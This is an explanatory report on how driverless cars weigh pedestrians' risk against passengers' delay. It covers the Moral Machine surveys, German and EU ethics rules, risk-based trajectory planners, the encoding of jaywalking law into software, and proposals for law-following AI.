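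Designers could try to reduce protection only for able-bodied adults with a crossing nearby. But the car would have to recognize those people, and the detectors researchers have tested are noticeably worse at detecting children than adults. Kauppinen himself thinks humans are better than AI systems at quick judgements about responsibility. Ricky, for example, worked out what was going on from the students' appearance and the time of year, which a car might not manage. Kauppinen sees this gap as a reason to restrict self-driving cars in places where they will often meet people. A less drastic response is to leave blame out of the car's calculations.

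In ordinary driving, where the choice is between a short delay and somebody's safety, the stronger argument is for protecting people equally, whether or not they broke a crossing rule. Rule-breaking matters more in the rare case where a car must endanger one of two people and only one of them created the problem.

### What the Moral Machine asked people

Many people think that when a car is certain to kill someone, it should give lower priority to protecting those who broke the rules. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of an online game about such cases, in which some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million choices. In each scenario, a driverless car's brakes had failed, and the player decided whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in up to nine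 ways, including age, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally. This preference was about equally strong in the three broad groups of countries that Awad and colleagues identified (Western, Eastern and Southern), but it varied more between individual countries. It tended to be stronger in richer countries and in those with stronger legal institutions. Awad and colleagues suggested that people elsewhere were more tolerant of illegal crossing because they were used to seeing others break rules without punishment.

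The game is weak evidence about jaywalking in the middle of a block. In the supplement to the study, Awad and colleagues explain that the pedestrians who broke the law were on a zebra crossing against a red signal, where it is easier to demand that people wait. The game also didn't let players slow the car, and it treated every death as certain. Its players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

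In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the game forced people to discriminate. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered. Equal treatment was also the most common choice when the groups differed in lawfulness.

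The Moral Machine researchers replied that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. In another survey of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded that option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and social status, but 53.1% wanted it to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. That figure is too close to half to establish a majority among Americans generally, but its contrast with the other results suggests that people distinguish between judging someone for who they are and for what they have done.

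The reply also included answers from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where it ended up. Players could choose equal treatment by moving a slider to the middle, but that was not the most common answer on lawfulness. The preference for lawful pedestrians therefore seems real, though its strength depends on how researchers ask. None of the surveys asked whether a car should drive past a waiting jaywalker at full speed to save its passenger a second, a choice planners face far more often.

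### Germany's rule on people who are not involved

Popular preferences can also be unfair, so some governments have asked experts for principles. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the national automobile club and a bishop, but apparently nobody from a pedestrians' organisation. The commission's ninth rule prohibits cars from choosing victims by age, gender or other personal features. Under the same rule, people "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

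The rule doesn't define "non-involved". On one reading, the people who brought the car are involved and no pedestrian is, so a car may not sacrifice a jaywalker to save its passenger. On another, a jaywalker is involved too, having helped to create the risk, and only a bystander like Sven is not. The first reading fits the commission's explanation slightly better, because the commission raises the principle while discussing whether a car's user must give way to others. Awad and colleagues seem to have meant the second, since they thought tolerance of illegal crossing made the rule harder to apply in some countries.

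The commission's test for programming a car to reduce the number of people injured is more useful here. The commission said such programming could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user "in equal measure", and compared it to vaccination, which benefits everyone beforehand even though it harms a few. A fleet that cut injuries by 90% at crosswalks and by 50% mid-block would make everyone safer but fail this test, because the risk would fall less for people crossing mid-block.

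That seems too strict if it would keep such a fleet off the road. Experts appointed by the European Commission proposed a lower minimum in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which is that no category of road user should be at more risk from driverless cars than from a suitable benchmark of conventional driving. Judging by the crash figures so far, Waymo's cars probably meet that minimum for people crossing mid-block if the benchmark is the average driver.

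The European experts also wanted cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists, for example, suffer a large share of deaths relative to their time on the road, regulators could require cars to slow down near them and give them more room. The experts suggested similar care around young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired vision. They would allow this only if the car could recognise these people reliably and the change did not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level. Their scheme bases protection on who suffers most, and makes no exception for people who break crossing rules.

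Similarly, they considered a car's choice of whom to hit in an unavoidable crash acceptable by default if the car had followed the report's principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. This standard covers the car's approach speed, which the Moral Machine leaves out.

### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Engineers can write such principles into a planner. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one that works in four steps:

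1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user, including the car's occupants.
2. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, comfort and slow progress. If no path is acceptable, it counts only risk.
4. It picks the cheapest path, and plans again a moment later.

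Risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The harm estimate runs from 0 to 1 and comes from American crash data on serious injuries. It depends on speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person has a vehicle around them, but not on age or gender. The risk cost is:

average risk + inequality + worst harm − responsibility discount

Designers can give each term a different weight. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Worst harm is the most serious injury that could happen, however unlikely. The planner raises it to a power to shrink it, because it would otherwise outweigh the other terms. The discount makes the planner count less of the risk to anyone responsible for the danger.

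An invented example shows what the discount can do. Suppose the taxi has a 1% chance of hitting the woman at the kerb if it keeps its speed, with an expected harm of 0.5. Slowing early cuts the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to 0.2, but slightly raises the passenger's risk of a rear-end crash. The table weights all three terms equally, raises the worst harm to the tenth power and multiplies everything by 10,000.

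| | Keep speed | Slow early |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the woman | 50 | 2 |
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 3 |
| Average risk | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Inequality | 49 | 1 |
| Worst harm | 9.8 | 0 |
| **Risk cost** | **84.3** | **3.5** |
| **Risk cost with a 90% discount for the woman** | **61.8** | **2.6** |

Slowing reduces the cost by about 81 without the discount and by about 59 with it. If the designers set the cost of the delay at 70, the car slows for her only when it doesn't blame her. Even so, a 90% discount lowers the cost of keeping speed by only about a quarter, because it applies to the average and leaves the other two terms alone. (The published formula for the discount omits a division by the number of road users, which it needs to work as Geisslinger and colleagues describe. Without it, a large discount could make the planner count danger to a rule-breaker as a benefit.)

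The planner assigns responsibility partly by traffic law. It maps the area that each person could physically and legally reach, and a person who collides with the car outside that area may be responsible. A planner designed for fairness can therefore reintroduce the jaywalker as a category. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign motor vehicles a small amount of responsibility however well they are driven, because of the danger they pose. They acknowledge that a car can't easily distinguish someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone running for their life.

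They hoped the discount would discourage people from jumping in front of cars they know will stop. It could do that only if pedestrians knew about it and thought it made a car noticeably more likely to hit them, and that belief would frighten careful people as well.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenes from the United States, Europe and China. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the fairer planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists. The car's risk rose slightly, by less than the others' risks fell. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

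In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in estimating risk. They also left the responsibility discount out of the test because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car, so the improvement in risk came from a planner that didn't factor in responsibility.

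They gave no figure for the extra travel time, so nobody can judge whether the protection caused only a small delay. The planner penalizes slow progress, and the delay depends on the weight that designers choose for that penalty. A follow-up could run both planners on the same streets and report the seconds lost for each reduction in risk.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) shows that it also matters whose view of the danger a planner uses. It describes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. The risk other people faced generally differed from the risk the car calculated, so a planner that minimises risk only from the car's perspective could increase theirs. The car drove more conservatively when others would have found its next move hard to predict. Such caution would have helped the father in Noe Valley, who could not tell whether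 the Waymo rolling toward his daughter was about to stop.

### Putting the duty of care above the traffic code

Another approach ranks rules instead of adding up risks. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel, the engineer J. Christian Gerdes and colleagues proposed that the car put its duty of care to every road user first, actively avoiding harm second, and following the traffic code third.

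They based this order on existing law. American courts accept necessity as a defence for breaking a traffic rule when there was no other reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. In a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court has said that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane, so the cyclist did not lose protection by being in the wrong place.

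D'Amato and colleagues applied the rules to a pedestrian who suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the car can't stop in time and the other lane is empty, it may cross the line, pass the pedestrian and return. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because it may not solve one person's emergency by endangering someone else. Neither outcome depends on who had the right of way. The duty to brake when a crash is unavoidable also covers a case that RSS appears to leave open.

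The ban on creating a second collision goes too far if read literally, because it would stop the car from scraping an empty parked car to avoid hitting a person. Germany's commission, by contrast, required cars to accept damage to property if this prevents an injury. A designer could combine the two rules by giving bystanders strict protection and parked cars almost none.

D'Amato and colleagues thought that developers could turn these principles into engineering requirements without new laws or "endless philosophical debate". That may be true once the pedestrian is in the road. Before then, the car must keep a minimum distance that depends partly on the traffic code and on what others can reasonably expect. They warned that a distance based on extreme behaviour would slow traffic and leave the car fewer ways to escape. As with RSS, if designers don't think it is reasonable to step out mid-block,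 they can let the car pass the woman at full speed.

Somebody therefore has to choose these numbers, and companies might not choose them in pedestrians' favour. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) suggests that firms would probably not accept ethical limits that reduced their profits, because they respond mostly to their customers. Reed and colleagues want governments to set the goals with citizens' help and revise them as they gain experience. Regions could then make different choices, but each would have to state publicly how it weighs a passenger's delay against a pedestrian's risk, and whether the answer changes when the pedestrian is jaywalking.

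## Legal categories in AI specifications: can a designer adopt them without taking sides?

A company that doesn't want to state how it weighs a passenger's delay against a pedestrian's risk can say that its cars follow the law, and that legislators have already decided who waits for whom, so its engineers don't have to. Developers of other AI systems can give a similar answer when asked whose values their software contains. How good the answer is depends on whether and how a legal category changes when developers translate it from statute into software.

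### Four ways in

An engineer can write the category as a constraint, a condition that every trajectory must meet. California law requires a pedestrian crossing mid-block to yield to vehicles near enough to be an "immediate hazard". A police officer or a jury can decide what that means from the facts of each case, but an engineer writing a constraint has to set a number in advance that applies on every street. If the number is three seconds, a taxi at 30 mph has priority over anyone who steps out less than 40 metres ahead. If it is five seconds, the distance is 67 metres. A pedestrian who steps out 50 metres ahead of the taxi would break the five-second rule but not the three-second one, and the legislature chose neither number.

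The category can also enter as a prediction about what people will do. Human drivers temper the legal rule by watching the person. A man with one foot off the kerb who is glancing over his shoulder is probably about to cross, whatever the rule. Uber's car in Tempe did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so the category could override such evidence. Engineers can correct these mistakes fairly easily, because they can compare each forecast with what people did. But even an accurate forecast can reinforce the behaviour it predicts. People have learned to wait mid-block partly because of a century of rules, fines and fast cars, and a car that correctly predicts they will wait gives them another reason to do so.

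A third route is the measure of success. In *towards a digital highway code*, a set of slides from the British self-driving company FiveAI, Whiteside (2019) defined safe driving as not crashing and not causing others to crash. "Good" driving also had to maintain traffic flow, which requires a decision about whose movement counts. Suppose a taxi with one passenger waits five seconds so that ten schoolchildren can cross, each of whom would otherwise have waited 20 seconds for a gap. Counting only vehicles gives a loss of five seconds, while counting people gives a net gain of 195 seconds. At-fault collision scores involve a similar choice about blame. A planner that stops for a reason missing from the formula gets a lower score, even if a human driver could have explained the same reason to a court.

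Training data can bring in legal categories without anyone writing them down. Recordings of human drivers show them using discretion, such as when they wave people across, creep forward or wait, but don't show their reasons. If a driver stopped mid-block because she recognised a neighbour, a network trained on the recording can only link the stop to something else in the images, or to nothing. It may also learn discretion that nobody should copy, like that of the Portland drivers who stopped less readily for Black men at a crosswalk. When the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on British road rules for automated vehicles, they considered whether somebody should audit training data.

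### The digital highway code

In 2019, researchers writing with a self-driving company proposed a public "digital highway code", a complete, machine-readable set of traffic laws, official advice and driving conventions. In *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) examined what such a code might do to the rules of British roads. Interviews with people in the industry prompted the study. One computer scientist complained that the law often settles who is liable only after a crash, when he wanted to know in advance.

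Tennant and colleagues sorted the rules of the road into four layers: what physics allows, what the law requires, what official guidance advises, and what people normally do. Drivers, police and courts use common sense to manage the gaps between these layers. For example, the Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show they are there, but British drivers routinely flash them to let others go first. In a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, 88% agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

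Tennant and colleagues expected code to flatten these layers, harden rules that are now soft, and standardise rules that vary from place to place. Flattening could happen in a planner, for example, because an engineer has to make each advisory "should" in the Highway Code a requirement, attach a penalty to ignoring it, or leave it out. These predictions were based on history and earlier research rather than on observations of driverless cars, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could accurately foresee the technology's effects.

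Removing discretion from a crossing rule is probably bad for pedestrians. Kansas City's police relaxed enforcement when people resisted the early jaywalking law, but a car programmed to assume priority mid-block will keep doing so. Discretion also softens speed limits, though, since British police tolerate some speeding. Tennant and colleagues cite an estimate that in-car technology that eliminated nearly all speeding could halve fatal crashes. Whether removing discretion helps or harms pedestrians therefore depends on whether engineers remove it from the rules for drivers or only from the rules for walkers. In their consultation, the British law commissions asked both whether automated cars could exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances and whether they could edge through pedestrians.

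Human discretion has also been unfair to some people, as the racial gaps in jaywalking tickets suggest. Software that applied a rule identically to everyone would remove that unfairness, but it would consistently reproduce any unfairness in the rule itself.

### Could any such specification be neutral?

Several writers on technology would say no. Tennant and colleagues draw on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "technology legislates the conditions of human existence", and on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as a device that people delegate the enforcement of a rule to. Drivers can't plead with a speed bump as they could with a police officer. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star similarly argued that any set of categories favours some points of view over others.

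For driverless cars, the argument goes like this:

1. Traffic law's categories divide space, delay and danger among groups of people.
2. To turn a category into software, a designer has to settle questions that the written rule leaves to drivers, officers and courts.
3. However the designer settles them, some group does better and another does worse.
4. A designer who adopts a legal category therefore takes a side.

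The premise that traffic rules divide space, delay and danger is true of right of way, but not of every rule. For example, a designer who adopts the rule to keep right favours nobody.

The need to settle open questions is clearest with words like "hazard", "near" and "reasonable". The German researchers had to decide what "near the crosswalk" meant when they turned it into a zone on a grid. The rule for a red light leaves much less to settle. A designer can also leave some questions open, for instance by having the car slow down whenever it is unsure whether a rule applies.

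The claim that somebody always does worse is the weakest part of the argument. Better forecasts of who will cross reduce both injuries to pedestrians and hard braking for passengers. Some choices also make almost no difference, such as giving way at 41 metres instead of 40. The claim does hold for the speed at which a car passes someone standing at the kerb, because driving slower protects the pedestrian but delays the passenger.

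So the argument succeeds for right of way, though not for legal terms in general. It doesn't give designers a reason to avoid legal terms, because they would also have to take sides when building a planner without them. Even if the planner used only distances, speeds and probabilities, somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give a second of delay. The argument does show that a company can't explain its numbers merely by pointing to a statute that doesn't contain them.

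### The authority of enacted law

A designer could accept all this and still claim to be neutral in a different sense. A judge who enforces a law she would have voted against affects who wins and loses, but she isn't imposing her own preferences. Lawyers and computer scientists have recently defended a similar role for AI systems.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They mainly had in mind agents that do office work on a computer, not cars. They argued that an agent that only does what its user intends will help a criminal commit crimes, and that an agent with ethical limits chosen by its developer reflects the views of a small group. They consider the law morally imperfect but, in a republic, the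 most legitimate source of values available, because elected representatives pass it and independent judges can strike it down. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, and the courts have procedures for settling what it means, while ethics has no equivalent of a final court of appeal.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of designing AI to operate in line with legal rules and methods. It stresses that lawmaking is open, at least in principle. Members of the public can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, but they have little say in the documents that AI companies write to govern their systems.

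The history of jaywalking gives this argument some support. Kansas City's council repealed its jaywalking ordinance by a public vote, but no public body voted when Waymo made its cars more assertive around crosswalks. People who object to a statute can read it and know which officials to vote out. A company that followed its own ethics might well treat pedestrians better than the law does, but its next chief executive could end that policy without telling anyone.

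The same history also weakens the case. The Los Angeles council voted for the 1925 ordinance, but car interests had chosen the man who drafted it. In Britain, according to Tennant and colleagues, the first Highway Code carried advertisements from two motoring organisations, and its architect was vice-chairman of one of them. Kolt and colleagues discuss "legal endogeneity", in which those the law is supposed to control end up controlling it. They worry that this could happen if AI systems help to write the rules that govern them, and motordom's influence on traffic law is an older example. Still, a law with a bad origin keeps some authority as long as the public has had a real chance to change it since.

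A more serious difficulty is that the authority belongs to the law as a whole, not to individual rules taken from it. The California legislature required pedestrians to yield mid-block but also preserved the driver's duty of care toward them. A company whose planner includes the first rule and omits the second has itself chosen to apply only part of what the legislature decided.

Following the law also leaves a company with many choices. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. A taxi can normally slow down beside a waiting woman without breaking the law, and it can also legally pass her at the speed limit if conditions make that speed reasonable, so the company can't say that the law made it choose the faster speed.

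*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) analyzes the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues and highlights one of its arguments from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agents are legally responsible for their own lawbreaking so that their employers can't profit by shifting harm onto outsiders. A taxi company that saves time by driving fast past pedestrians profits in a similar way. But if driving that way is legal, a car that only refuses illegal orders will do it when told to.

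### When software misstates the law: public benefits

The public can challenge a published rule effectively only if the software applies that rule. The software did not always do so when American welfare agencies automated decisions about public benefits, largely to contain costs. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers put incorrect rules into the systems, usually through mistakes or inattention. The software then denied people benefits, or cut them off, without explanation. Many found the decisions hard to challenge because the systems kept no record that would let anyone reconstruct the reasons.

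The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that programmers routinely change policy when they translate it into code, which gives them a policymaking power that nobody can effectively review. Appeals helped less than they should have because hearing officers tended to assume the computer was right.

Citron also found a flaw in the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone before taking away a benefit. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case, they weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose it costs $200,000 to work out what a program is doing, and the person at the hearing has lost $3,000. The expense looks absurd, but if the same error has affected 1,000 people, finding it would recover $3 million. A court that looks at one case at a time will keep deciding that the investigation isn't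 worth it.

The same calculation applies to a fleet of taxis. Nobody will hire experts to find out why one of them drove quickly past a woman at the kerb without touching her, even though thousands of cars may run the same code. As with the benefits systems, an unintended error can repeat in every similar case.

Pedestrians are worse off than benefit claimants in some ways. A claimant whose payments stop knows that something has happened and can ask for a hearing, but a pedestrian waiting as driverless taxis go by has no decision to appeal. An investigator could also find the wrong rule in benefits software by comparing it with the regulations, whereas no statute gives the correct speed for passing a person who might step into the road. However, driverless cars record much of what they detect and do, so a regulator with access to those records could investigate them far more easily than the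 early benefits systems.

### Unjust and disputed law

Supporters of law-following AI accept that some laws are bad. Kolt and colleagues are clear that an AI system should refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery. They are much less certain about laws that are not openly immoral but reflect or amplify inequality. Letting a system choose which laws to obey might undermine the principle that the law applies equally to everyone. They suggest international human rights law as one possible guide. Jaywalking rules are among these uncertain cases, and human rights treaties are unlikely to specify how fast a vehicle should drive past a bus stop.

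O'Keefe and colleagues would limit the list of laws that an AI agent has to follow, since obeying every law could be too burdensome. They give the law against jaywalking as an example of a less important one, and write that it matters much more for agents to refrain from murder. The example fits a sidewalk delivery robot better than a driverless car, which can't jaywalk but has to respond to people who do. A list of laws for the car to obey won't fully determine how it should treat them.

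One proposal is that an agent could predict how a court would rule when the law is disputed, though many questions never reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore improper ways of influencing the result, such as bribing the judge.

The question came up again in August 2025, when more than 40 scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a system should follow the words of a law or its purpose, and how it should handle rules that divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and corporations. They concluded that designers would have to make explicit choices about interpretation and values.

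Under Illinois's crosswalk rule, a car designed to follow the wording can drive past a woman waiting at the kerb, while one designed to follow the purpose, presumably to let people cross safely, would stop for her. The designers of either car could claim that it follows the law. So even as supporters of law-following AI describe it, designers still have to take sides, although they gain a shared text and methods to argue from.

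How strictly a car should follow the law is also an open question. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automated compliance could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways legislators never intended. Kolt and colleagues note that a car that obeyed every traffic law might disrupt practices the public tacitly accepts, such as speeding in a medical emergency. In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve. New York's repeal fits that view, since the city dropped a ban that police rarely enforced. Pedestrians can still disobey the law around driverless cars, but doing so could become more dangerous if designers assumed that everyone would wait.

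### What a repeal would change in a fleet

Kolt and colleagues see it as an advantage of legal alignment that its target updates "automatically" when legislatures amend or repeal a rule. The software does not update automatically, and they acknowledge that developers would have to keep revising both the legal material they use and the tests they run. A designer can edit a written instruction in minutes, but retraining a model may take far more work.

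Laws on crossing the street are a good test of whether a designer can adopt legal categories without taking sides. The table compares what a company would have to do after California limited police stops for jaywalking in 2023 and after Washington State allowed cities to create shared streets in 2025.

| Where the category sits | California | Washington's shared streets |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No change, because pedestrians must still yield | Give pedestrians priority and apply the lower speed limit on each street a city designates |
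| Prediction | Check whether more people now cross mid-block | Expect people to walk anywhere in the road |
| Measure of success | No change required | Stop treating the lane as the car's when scoring contacts |
| Training data | Add recordings made since the change | Add recordings from shared streets |

In California, the software would have needed to change only if pedestrians began to cross differently, and it might have adapted slowly. Suppose the chance that a person standing mid-block will step out rises from 1% to 3% after a repeal, and nine-tenths of a company's recordings are older than the change. A model that gives every recording equal weight will estimate the chance at 1.2%. The simplified planner from the start of the report, with a penalty of 50 for a dangerous conflict and 1 for slowing down, will then calculate an expected penalty of 0.6 for keeping speed and drive on. The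 true figure is 1.5, so it should slow down. The company could fix this by giving recent recordings more weight, but someone would have to realise that the repeal had made the older ones misleading.

An explicit category is still easier to change in a fleet than in a population of drivers. Los Angeles needed a publicity campaign to teach people its crossing rules in 1925, whereas a company can send every car an update. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that change could be too easy, because one district judge's ruling might alter the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

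Tennant and colleagues are more concerned that the rules could become permanent. If cities built special lanes for driverless cars, or pressed pedestrians to carry electronic tags that sensors could detect, this would be expensive to undo. They fear a lock-in like the twentieth century's dependence on cars, and want regulators to use digital technology to keep streets flexible. Both concerns are reasonable because they apply to different things. A rule in a file is easy to replace, but driving behavior learned from old recordings is harder to find, and a street rebuilt to suit the software may last for decades.

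Outsiders can't easily tell how a particular fleet responded to the repeals. According to Kolt and colleagues, the public can't see in detail what part, if any, the law plays in the design of widely used AI systems. An operator could show its response by listing the constraints, forecasts, scores and training data it changed after each new crossing law, and by publishing the average speed at which its cars passed people standing mid-block before and after each law. Researchers with a radar gun could check the speeds without the company's help if they started measuring before the law changed.
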